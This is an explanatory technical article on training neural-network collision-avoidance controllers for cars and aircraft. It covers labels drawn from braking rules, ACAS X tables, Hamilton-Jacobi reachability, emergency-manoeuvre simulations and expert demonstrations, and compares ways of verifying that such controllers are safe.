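# Training neural collision-avoidance controllers from rule-based labels and verifying their safety

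## Collision avoidance as a decision a network can learn

A collision-avoidance controller decides whether a vehicle may carry on or must brake, turn, climb or descend. Engineers have long written these controllers by hand, as formulas or if-then rules. More recently, they have also trained neural networks to make the decision. They take a rule or table that already gives good answers, compute its answers for many situations, and adjust the network until its answers match. The resulting network is small and fast. Its safety is harder to establish, because a network that closely fits its training examples can still behave differently in situations between them.

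### The controller and its loop

The *state* of an encounter is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as distance, speed and heading. An *action* is something the vehicle can do in response. In a cockpit, the action is usually an *advisory*, an instruction that the pilot carries out. A *controller*, or *policy*, is a function that takes a state and returns an action. It has no memory beyond what the state contains, so aircraft systems include the previous advisory in the state so that the controller can keep its advice consistent from one moment to the next.

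The controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the state, the controller returns an action, the vehicle moves under that action for a short time, and the sensors measure again. The time between two decisions is the *control period*. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres between decisions if the control period is one second, and 2 metres if it is a tenth of a second. Each action also affects which states come next, so one poor decision can lead the vehicle into states where the controller performs even worse.

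### A car and two aircraft

The simpler of the two settings is a car approaching an obstacle. Its state needs little more than the distance to the obstacle and the speed at which the gap is closing. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) models an encounter of this kind with relative position, speed and acceleration, and adds a *control envelope*, a rule that fixes which actions the controller may take in each state. The envelope always permits full braking, but permits holding speed or accelerating only where the state meets a condition. Such a condition is an *analytic rule*, a formula derived from the laws of motion that determines which states or actions are safe. The stopping-distance formula is a familiar example. A car that always braked would satisfy the envelope but make no progress, so a network can usefully learn how to balance braking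 against other aims.

The other setting has two aircraft, the *ownship*, which the system can control, and the *intruder*, which it must avoid. The system tries to prevent a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which the two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten. Engineers count NMACs instead of actual collisions so that a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point.

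The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family includes ACAS Xa, which advises the pilots of large crewed aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, which is for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released two open-source research versions, HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS). At the time, some of the ACAS X systems were still in development and closed to the public.

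| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the intruder is | Range, 0 to 50,000 ft; bearing, −180° to 180° | Relative altitude, −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| How the aircraft move | Relative heading, −180° to 180°; ownship speed, fixed at 200 ft/s; intruder speed, fixed at 185 ft/s | Vertical rates of ownship and intruder, each −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min |
| Countdown | Time to loss of vertical separation, 0 to 80 s | Time to loss of horizontal separation, 0 to 40 s |
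| Previous advisory | One of 5 | One of 9 |
| Advisories | Clear of conflict; weak left; weak right; strong left; strong right | Clear of conflict; do not climb; do not descend; descend or climb at 1,500 ft/min or more; strengthen descent or climb to at least 1,500 ft/min; strengthen descent or climb to at least 2,500 ft/min |
| States in the table | 21.8 million | 36.4 million |

The countdown lets each system handle a three-dimensional encounter with commands in only one plane. HCAS can turn the ownship but cannot make it climb, so it reduces the vertical geometry to one number, the seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. VCAS does the same with the horizontal geometry. Both systems issue one advisory per second, and each advisory allows the pilot a range of responses. In HCAS, a weak turn means 1 to 2 degrees per second, a strong turn means 2 to 4, and "clear of conflict"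 allows turns of up to 1.5 degrees per second in either direction.

These are reduced models of the real systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares HCAS with the ACAS Xu standard. The public HCAS code fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. A table covering the full standard at similar spacing would need about 1.2 billion states for each portion of the problem that HCAS covers with 53,792. A proof about HCAS shows that a method works on a problem with this structure, but not whether it would work at full size.

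### From rules to a table

Large airliners have carried an older system, TCAS, since the 1990s, which uses hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, projects a standard climb and a standard descent with five seconds' delay for the pilot, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it and about 62 when both did and their pilots followed its advice. The rules have proved hard to maintain because changing one can affect both collision risk and alert rate in ways that engineers struggle to predict. Denser traffic has also brought more and more needless alerts.

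ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of scores. Its designers describe the encounter as a *Markov decision process*, with a set of possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. There is a large penalty for reaching a collision state and a smaller one for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. *Dynamic programming* then works backwards from when the countdown reaches zero. For each action in each state one step earlier, it averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probability, and stores the result as that action's score. The best score becomes the state's value, and the procedure moves back another step.

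In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state every second and issues the advisory with the best score. In a Flight Safety Foundation example that expresses the scores as costs, ACAS X selected levelling off because it had the lowest cost, 0.1.

The table's scores balance collisions against nuisance alerts, so a high score does not guarantee that a state is safe. In an illustrative policy that Katz and colleagues plot, the best choice is sometimes to issue no advisory. This happens when the intruder is at nearly the same height but still some way off, because it is better to wait until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. It also happens when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it.

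Regulators have accepted collision-avoidance systems that take their decisions from a table. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* records that the organization's council adopted provisions for ACAS X in March 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry ACAS Xa instead of the older logic and exempts uncrewed aircraft from having to carry either.

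### From a table to a network

Networks came into use in this field because the table for ACAS Xu's turning advisories was so large. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, began with a version that designers had already cut from hundreds of gigabytes by a factor of 180, by removing most of the states. It still held 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and took up more than 2 GB. A representation for existing avionics ought to fit in about 120 MB. Modern hardware could easily store 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. Conventional compression had been enough for the smaller vertical tables of an early ACAS Xa but could not shrink this table enough, whereas the network took up 2.4 MB.

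Flight computers still have little memory. Christensen and colleagues report that the latest variants of one widely used flight computer have 512 MB, while embedding the ACAS Xu table takes at least 4 GiB. In the research versions, replacing the tables with networks cut storage from 40.6 MB to 442 KB for HCAS and from 1.22 GB to 103 KB for VCAS. The VCAS figure somewhat overstates the savings from using networks, because Julian and Kochenderfer trained those networks only for intruders in level flight. That restriction removes one input and would by itself make the table 39 times smaller.

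A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s the weights and *b* the constant. Such a unit is called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. Suppose a unit in the car's network has a weight of −1 for the distance in metres, a weight of 2 for the speed in metres per second, and a *b* of zero. At 20 metres per second and a distance of 60 metres, the sum is −20, so the unit returns 0. At the same speed and a distance of 30 metres, it returns 10, and its output keeps growing as the distance shrinks.

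Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The HCAS and VCAS networks have five layers of 25 units, followed by a final layer that doesn't set negative numbers to zero. This final layer produces one score per advisory, and the controller issues the advisory with the highest score. Because a ReLU is linear on either side of a single bend, the whole network is piecewise linear, and verification tools such as Reluplex exploit that structure. HCAS uses 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight countdown values, while VCAS uses nine networks.

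Julian and colleagues trained the network to output the advisories' scores, rather than the winning advisory alone, because ACAS X needs the scores to handle noisy sensors and multiple intruders. When sensors are noisy, the system averages the scores over several likely states, and when there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each.

Training starts from random weights. A program runs a batch of states through the network, compares the network's scores with those in the table, and computes the *loss*, which is the average error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to the next batch. Julian and Kochenderfer used batches of 512 and went through the data 3,000 times, which took 15 minutes for each HCAS network. Their loss penalizes an error more heavily when it could change which advisory has the best score. An analytic rule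 can replace the table. The training targets are then the labels, safe or unsafe, that the rule assigns to states or actions, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

### Three claims about a trained network

"The network is safe" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Learning the decision may mean that the network picks the same action as the rule or table at the tested points. In HCAS it does so 97.9% of the time. A computer can test every state in the table, since there are only 53,792 per network, but real encounters fall between those states. The table has 32 values for range, spaced about 1,600 feet apart on average, more than three times the horizontal NMAC distance.

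A stronger claim is that the network agrees with the rule on all inputs, including the infinitely many untested ones. Proving this requires a mathematical argument that covers whole regions of inputs at once. If the rule is a table, the claim also needs a convention for inputs between grid points, where the table has no entries. Julian and colleagues used the nearest grid point, whereas Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as blending the neighbouring entries. A network could agree with the table everywhere under one convention but not under the other.

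A network that agrees perfectly with its rule also reproduces the rule's errors, so agreement does not prove that the vehicle never collides. If a stopping-distance formula assumes a dry road, a network that copies it exactly will still hit the obstacle on ice. Disagreement can be harmless or even helpful. The first ACAS Xu network of Julian and colleagues chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of states, yet over 1.5 million simulated encounters the probability of an NMAC was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. They attribute such gains to the network's smoother interpolation between grid points.

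Those figures estimate a rate, and very low rates are hard to estimate. Katz and colleagues point out that if an NMAC occurred once in a billion encounters, a reliable estimate would take billions of simulations. Proving that no collision can happen requires covering every sequence of states the loop can produce and stating the assumptions about the pilot, the intruder and the limits of both aircraft. It is not enough to prove that the network recommends a strong right turn whenever an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer regard such properties as sanity checks because they leave out how the encounter develops over time.

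Researchers and engineers disagree about which of these claims a safe controller needs and how to establish it. Some think a close fit to the rule, backed by extensive testing, is enough. Others want *open-loop verification*, which proves properties of the network's outputs over whole regions of input without modelling motion. Supporters of *closed-loop verification* argue that only an analysis of the network and vehicle together, as they interact over time, can rule out a collision. A fourth group would first prove that the rule itself prevents collisions, and then that the network never breaks it. A fifth would build the safeguard into the system, either in training, by using proof to help shape the weights, or in operation, with a run-time monitor that checks each proposed action against the rule and replaces any that fails.

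## How a rule produces safe and unsafe labels

An analytic rule can supply as many training examples as a network needs, because a computer can apply it to invented encounters without anyone driving or flying them. Each example pairs a state with one or more labels. A *state label* records whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision, and an *action label* records whether a given action keeps the collision avoidable. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, defines safety similarly for an off-road vehicle that must reach a waypoint. In that paper, a state is safe if the vehicle can still reach the waypoint from it, and an action is safe if it does not immediately take the vehicle out of the safe states. Both kinds of label depend on what can happen later, so the vehicle's current distance from an obstacle is not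 enough to determine them.

### The braking rule

Suppose a car is travelling at *v* m/s straight towards a stationary obstacle *d* metres away. It can brake at *b* m/s² and accelerate at *A* m/s², and its controller makes a decision every *T* seconds.

Under full braking, the car stops after *v*/*b* seconds. Its speed falls steadily from *v* to zero, so it averages *v*/2 and covers *v*²/(2*b*) metres before stopping. The state is safe if the obstacle is farther away than that:

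$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Accelerating needs more room, because the car cannot start braking until the next decision. During one control period it covers *vT* + *AT*²/2 metres and its speed rises to *v* + *AT*. Its stopping distance from the new speed is

$$\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{A}{b}\left(\frac{AT^2}{2}+Tv\right)$$

Adding the distance covered during the period gives the condition for accelerating:

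$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{AT^2}{2}+Tv\right)$$

In the factor (*A*/*b* + 1), the 1 accounts for the distance travelled while accelerating, and *A*/*b* accounts for the extra braking distance at the higher speed. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses this condition to decide when a robot may accelerate. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) also gives a car two thresholds, the minimum safe distance for a full decision cycle and the shorter distance the car needs if it brakes at once.

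A car at 20 m/s that can brake at *b* = 5 m/s² needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. If it accelerates at *A* = 2 m/s² for one period of *T* = 0.5 s, it covers 10.25 m, reaches 21 m/s and then needs 44.1 m to stop, so the threshold for accelerating is 54.35 m. The table gives the labels at three distances, along with a *geometric label*, which marks a state safe if the vehicle is not touching an obstacle now.

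| Distance | Geometric label | State label | Label for braking | Label for accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50 m | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 60 m | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

A state always has the same label as braking in that state. While the car brakes, its distance from the obstacle and its remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin between them stays constant. A car in a safe state therefore always has at least one safe action, which is to brake. Proofs that the car stays safe for all time rely on this fact.

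The labels are correct only for the values used to compute them. With a control period of 0.1 s, the threshold for accelerating would be about 42.8 m, so accelerating at a distance of 45 m would be safe with this shorter period but unsafe with the longer one. If the car could brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 50 m to stop, and the state labels between 40 and 50 m would be wrong.

### Geometric and viability labels

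The geometric label in the table is wrong at 35 m. The car has not hit anything yet, but even under full braking it will reach the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A *viability label* marks a state safe only if some available manoeuvre can still prevent a collision, so it avoids this error. The state label from the braking rule is a viability label.

For the car, the two kinds of label disagree over a stretch of road as long as the stopping distance, which is 10 m at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. The stretch is zero for a vehicle that can stop instantly. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) includes a point robot among its test systems, whose controller sets its velocity directly. The robot can halt anywhere outside the obstacle, so geometric labels are correct for it.

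Geometric labels are nevertheless common for vehicles with momentum. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, report that most earlier work on learning barrier functions used them. A *barrier function* is a function of the state that is non-negative on a chosen safe set and meets conditions guaranteeing that the system can stay in that set. A network trained on geometric labels learns a smoothed outline of the obstacle, so it may fit the labels very closely and still classify states as safe when the vehicle cannot avoid a collision.

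### A labelling procedure

For the car, a labelling program needs five steps.

1. **Choose the ranges.** Fix *b*, *A* and *T*, and decide which states the network must handle, for example distances from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s.
2. **Sample states.** Draw a distance and a speed at random from those ranges, or take them from a grid, and repeat.
3. **Evaluate the rule.** Compute the thresholds for each state, compare them with the distance, and store a label for the state and for each action.
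4. **Balance the classes.** Count the safe and unsafe examples. If one class is much smaller, draw more of it or give its examples more weight in the loss.
5. **Add points near the boundary.** Draw a speed, compute the threshold for that speed, and place extra states a short distance on either side, such as within a metre.

Balancing matters because the sampled ranges determine how common unsafe states are. In the ranges above, the braking rule marks 30% of states unsafe. If the distances ran to 1,000 m, it would mark 3% unsafe, and a network that marked every state safe would match 97% of the labels. Vamsi and colleagues weighted unsafe states five times as heavily as safe ones. Yang and Sibai collected their training states by running a controller with no safety check, because one that avoided obstacles would have visited few unsafe states.

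Extra points near the boundary help because a small error there changes the label. Braking is safe and accelerating unsafe in only about a tenth of the states in the ranges above, so uniform sampling puts most of its points where the choice between the two actions doesn't affect whether the car can still stop. A formula gives the boundary in one calculation. If the labels come from a simulation, the program can find the boundary by starting from one safe and one unsafe state and repeatedly testing the midpoint between them.

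The program can also store the margin by which a state passes or fails, such as −5 m at 35 m and +10 m at 50 m. The margin distinguishes a state that barely passes from one with plenty of room, which a yes-or-no label does not.

### Every safe action or one best action

The braking rule can mark several actions safe in the same state. Holding speed (*A* = 0) has a threshold of 50 m. At 60 m the car may brake, hold its speed or accelerate. At 52 m it may brake or hold its speed. At 35 m no action is safe.

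Each label can record whether every action is safe, or it can record only the best action. Choosing the best action requires a preference that the safety rule does not contain. If the preference is to make progress, the best action is to accelerate at 60 m and to hold speed at 52 m. At 35 m no action is safe, but the label must still include one. Braking is the sensible choice because it reduces the impact speed.

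Mistakes also count differently under the two schemes. Suppose the best-action label at 52 m is "hold". A network that brakes instead loses some time, while one that accelerates makes a collision unavoidable. Each counts as one disagreement in the agreement rate. Labels for every action distinguish the two mistakes, because braking is marked safe and accelerating unsafe. But these labels do not specify which safe action to take, so the designer needs another way to choose.

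In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained networks on a table for VCAS, a research system for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. The table labels each state with the best-scoring advisory. Their safety check counted a network's advisory as an error only if it could lead to an unavoidable conflict while a safe alternative existed. A network could therefore depart from the label without failing the check. They excluded states in which no advisory could guarantee safety.

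States where an NMAC is unavoidable still need a training label. The VCAS table tended to choose "clear of conflict" in these states when the NMAC was imminent. Julian and colleagues did not want that advice just before a collision, so when less than six seconds remained, they used the table's advisory for six seconds remaining.

### Time to closest approach

The braking rule is short because full braking is always the car's best way out. Two aircraft can climb, descend or turn, and both are moving. The simplest way to label their encounters ignores manoeuvres altogether and extends both paths in straight lines. If **p** is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and **w** its relative velocity, the two aircraft are closest after

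$$t^* = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|^2}$$

seconds, at a distance of |**p** + *t*\***w**|. A rule can then mark the state unsafe if both the time and the distance fall below chosen limits.

The calculation takes a handful of operations, but it assumes that neither aircraft changes course. It also leaves out how fast the ownship can climb or turn, so the designer has to build that into the limits. A limit on time alone does badly when the aircraft close slowly. VCAS uses a related countdown to the loss of horizontal separation,

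$$\tau = \frac{r - r_p}{r_v}$$

where *r* is the horizontal distance, *r*ₚ the 500-foot NMAC radius and *r*ᵥ the closing speed. Two aircraft flying 600 feet apart and closing at 2 feet per second have a countdown of 50 seconds, although a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner.

The countdown also leaves out how long the danger lasts. In a head-on encounter, an intruder closing at 1,000 feet per second crosses the 1,000-foot-wide conflict zone in one second, while one closing at 100 feet per second takes ten. Because the VCAS networks receive τ but not the closing speed, Julian and colleagues had to assume the worst case in their safety check, that the intruder never leaves the zone after entering it. The resulting unsafe region covers every possible closing speed, but it also includes states that would be safe at most speeds.

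### Safe regions for climb and descent advisories

A more precise rule accounts for how the ownship will respond to an advisory. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) derives such rules for ACAS X and proves them with a theorem prover. For each advisory, the rules specify the intruder positions that will not lead to an NMAC if the pilot complies.

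Take an advisory to climb at a rate of at least *v*ₗₒ. The specification assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a rate of at least *a* until the aircraft reaches that climb rate. A pilot who does the bare minimum follows the *nominal trajectory*, which curves upwards and then becomes a straight climb. With vertical speeds measured relative to the intruder and an initial climb rate *v* no greater than *v*ₗₒ, the height gained after *t* seconds is

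$$h_n(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a}{2}t^2+vt & \text{if } 0\le t<\dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a}\\[2ex] v_{lo}\,t-\dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{if } t\ge\dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a}\end{cases}$$

A pilot who climbs harder than required will be above this path, so only the space below it is sure to stay clear. An intruder at horizontal distance *r* and relative height *h* is therefore safe if, at every time *t* from now on,

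$$|r-r_v t|>r_p \quad\text{or}\quad h<h_n(t)-h_p$$

where *h*ₚ is the vertical NMAC distance of 100 feet. At each moment the intruder must be either outside the horizontal radius or more than 100 feet below the nominal trajectory. A descent advisory gives the mirror image.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 500 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the ownship reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 3,280 feet apart when the pilot starts to respond. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the required distance grows to about 5,780 feet. The proved rule for delayed responses is stricter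 because it allows for a pilot who accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

Checking a condition at every future moment would be too slow for labelling billions of states. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived an equivalent set of formulas with no reference to *t*, each of which covers one range of distances. In the example, the ownship reaches its target climb rate before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the condition becomes

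$$h<\frac{v_{lo}}{r_v}(r-r_p)-\frac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a}-h_p$$

Putting in the numbers gives the same 3,280 feet.

These labels assume that the pilot must follow an advisory for the rest of the encounter. ACAS X designers found that too restrictive, because the system often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a second label, *safeable*, for an advisory that is already safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. To compute it, they take the lowest and highest paths the ownship could follow under the first advisory until the next one takes effect. They then test whether the strongest further climb from the lowest path, or the strongest descent from the highest, would avoid the intruder. For an initial descent advisory, the roles are reversed.

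The choice of label made a large difference in a check of the ACAS X tables, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines. Among some 196 billion states with no advisory yet in force, the table's choice failed the "safe" test about 15 billion times when another advisory would have passed. The "safeable" test covered all 648 billion states in the tables and produced between 32 million and 899 million such failures, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

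One of the remaining failures began with the aircraft 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, closing at only 90 feet per second. Both were descending, the ownship at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table's advisory was to maintain the ownship's descent. The strongest descent advisory available later was 2,500 feet per minute, too small a change to clear the intruder. An early climb advisory would have resolved the encounter.

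These rules are quick to evaluate, but proving them correct takes a lot of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method that automatically derives explicit safe regions from a trajectory. The rules also assume that the intruder flies straight and that the closing speed stays constant. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes these assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may also manoeuvre. It still has to limit the intruder's acceleration, because no rule can protect an ownship from a more agile aircraft that happens to make the worst possible manoeuvres.

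These formulas can label an advisory "unsafe" even when it would prevent a collision. Jeannin and colleagues proved that meeting the formulas' conditions is enough for safety, but not that it is necessary. A network trained on the labels will therefore learn to reject some advisories that would have worked.

### Dynamic-programming scores

The scores in an ACAS X table can also serve as labels. For a state *s* and action *a*, the score satisfies

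$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and *T* the probability of moving to state *s*′. The label is either the full list of scores or the action with the highest one. This method copes with uncertainty about what the pilot and intruder will do, and with several competing aims. It requires a probability for every transition, a cost for every outcome, and a calculation over the whole grid of states.

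The scores also weigh nuisance alerts, so no particular score naturally separates safe advisories from unsafe ones, and the highest-scoring advisory can even create a conflict. In one case from Jeannin and colleagues, the ownship was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that was 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither aircraft had changed course, the ownship would have passed well above the intruder. The table's advisory was not to climb. If the pilot had levelled off and received no further advice, the intruder would have descended into the conflict zone.

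A later advisory might have prevented the NMAC, so the case does not show that the full system would have failed. However, ACAS X developers had found the same behaviour in simulation and were correcting it.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates a viability label from a model of the vehicle's motion without requiring anyone to identify the best escape in advance. It assigns each state *z* the value

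$$V(z)=\max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{\text{disturbances}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(z(t))$$

Here ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative inside an obstacle. The value is the smallest clearance the vehicle will ever have if it responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances in the model. The vehicle can stay clear of obstacles if the value is positive, but not if it is negative.

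For the car with no disturbances, the best response is to brake, which gives a value of *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). At the three distances in the earlier example, the value is −5, 10 and 20 m. The braking rule is thus the solution to a reachability problem simple enough to work out by hand.

*Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation* (Toufighi, 2024) used reachability to label waypoints for a wheeled robot. A program first computed all the states from which the robot was not guaranteed to avoid the obstacles on a map. It then placed the robot on the map, rendered the view from its camera, and sampled waypoints the robot could reach within six seconds. If the path to a waypoint passed through any of those states, the program labelled the waypoint unsafe. The network had to learn to predict these labels from only the camera image and the robot's speed, without the map.

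The usual solvers work on a grid, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car's two-variable problem needs 10,000 points, while Toufighi's robot, with four variables, would need 100 million. A drone model with 13 variables would need 10²⁶, which is too many to compute.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) avoids the grid by searching over sequences of extreme inputs, such as full braking or full steering. This works for a large class of vehicle models in which motion depends linearly on the controls, because at each instant some extreme input is at least as good as any intermediate one. The search produced labels for models with up to 13 state variables, but because it is finite, it only approximates the true values.

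Derajić also bases the networks' design on the link between geometric and viability labels. The reachability value can never exceed the present clearance, so it equals that clearance minus a correction of zero or more. For the car, the correction is the stopping distance. The networks learn only the correction and subtract it from a distance computed directly, so their errors cannot cause a state inside a known obstacle to be marked as safe.

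### A library of emergency manoeuvres

A cheaper way to approximate viability is to simulate a few emergency manoeuvres and see whether any of them works. Vamsi and colleagues did this for a simulated small-scale race car with limited tyre grip, delayed motor response and a limit on how fast it could steer. Their library held 22 manoeuvres: three levels of braking combined with six ways of steering, plus four swerves at full throttle. For each state *x*, the program simulated every manoeuvre *μ* for 1.5 seconds and recorded its smallest clearance *c*. The label was

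$$y=\tanh\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\max_{\mu}\,c_\mu(x)\right)$$

where the constant κ sets the scale. The maximum picks out the manoeuvre that leaves the most room, and the tanh function compresses the result to between −1 and 1 without changing its sign. A positive label means that at least one manoeuvre keeps the car clear.

Geometric labels marked 8.57% of 12,000 sampled states around an obstacle as unsafe, while viability labels marked 10.95%. A collision was therefore already unavoidable in 2.60% of the states that the geometric labels marked safe. This proportion was 0.34% at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. These percentages depend on how close the sampled states are to the obstacle, but the braking rule predicts the increase with speed.

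A library of manoeuvres that is too small makes the labels too cautious, because it may leave out the one manoeuvre that works. With a single manoeuvre, 6.53% of geometrically safe states were marked unsafe. This share fell to 2.61% with eighteen manoeuvres and then stopped changing. A simulation that is too short can label unsafe states safe, because the car may collide just after it ends. The share of geometrically safe states marked unsafe was 2.52% with a horizon of 0.3 seconds and 2.60% with horizons of half a second or more. According to Vamsi and colleagues, the manoeuvres had brought the car to rest by half a second.

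The simulations used a learned model of the car, so the labels also contain that model's errors. After one second, its predicted position was typically 8.5 cm off. The network trained on the labels scored 1.70% of unsafe held-out states near obstacles as safe. Raising the score required for approval from 0 to 0.2 removed all of these errors in the test sample.

Vamsi and colleagues then built the network into a filter that adjusts a planner's commands as little as necessary to keep the car in the learned safe set. They tested the filter in simulation on 200 track layouts not used for tuning. They counted an episode as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

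| Controller | Unsafe at 3.5 m/s | Finished at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe at 4.0 m/s | Finished at 4.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1 | 172 | 12 | 168 |
| Planner with hand-written barrier | 58 | 122 | 70 | 55 |
| Planner with learned filter | 0 | 166 | 0 | 169 |

At 4.0 m/s the learned filter eliminated all 12 unsafe episodes without reducing the number of races finished. At 3.5 m/s, where the planner already almost never crashed, the filter made the car stall more often. The hand-written barrier was much less safe than no filter, with 29% of episodes unsafe at 3.5 m/s and 35% at 4.0 m/s. It did harm because its formula, though exact, was derived for a simpler vehicle whose tyres never slip and whose controls respond instantly.

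The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from viability labels, because the learned filter also had a better model of the car, a safety margin and a separate limit on sideways acceleration. Vamsi and colleagues tested versions without the margin and without the acceleration limit, but none with geometric labels instead of viability labels. The evidence for the labels themselves comes from the comparison of 12,000 states and the physics of stopping.

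The filter also fails when the car goes too fast. At 6 m/s the front tyres lose their grip, and the filter steers the car into the wall. It worked better on a slippery track. With 30% less grip and no retraining, the planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 layouts without the filter and on 1 with it. Vamsi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical car.

### Labels inferred from demonstrations

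All of these methods need someone to define what counts as failure. That is hard for behaviour such as tailgating, where it is easier to record good drivers than to write down the rule they follow. The recordings contain only safe states, so a program has to infer which states are unsafe. In October 2025, Yang and Sibai compared three ways of doing this.

The first, called iDBF, trains a network to imitate the expert, then simulates actions the expert would be unlikely to take and labels the resulting states unsafe. But an unusual action can be safe. When the demonstrations lie close together, a small departure from one often leads to a state close to another, so nearly identical states are labeled both safe and unsafe.

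ROCBF, an alternative method, labels states unsafe if they lie on the edge of the region that the expert visited. This avoids contradictory labels, but the algorithm has to find the edge correctly. In a test with an inverted pendulum, it mistook states near the upright position, which was the goal, for edge states and labelled them unsafe.

Yang and Sibai's own method also uses a controller that pursues the task but ignores safety. If the expert goes around a region that this controller would go through, the region is probably unsafe. The method trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from those that its current controller visits, uses the classifier as a new safety constraint, and repeats the process. It can still wrongly label unfamiliar states as unsafe. In the point-robot test, the demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, and the classifier also marked open space farther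 away as unsafe.

They trained barrier functions on each method's labels and on the true labels, then used each barrier to filter the controller's actions. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Test system | ROCBF | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
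| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

With iDBF, the quadrotor collided in 65.7% of runs. A lack of collisions does not prove that the labels are right, however. In the point-robot experiments, ROCBF marked so much safe space as unsafe that the robot rarely reached its goal.

The last two columns are the most informative to compare, because Yang and Sibai used the same kind of training data for both and changed only the labels. On the simpler systems, inferred labels worked nearly as well as true ones. On the quadrotor, which has six state variables, inferred labels led to about eleven times as many collisions as true ones. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that speeds up training. Without the shortcut, the collision rate was 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels.

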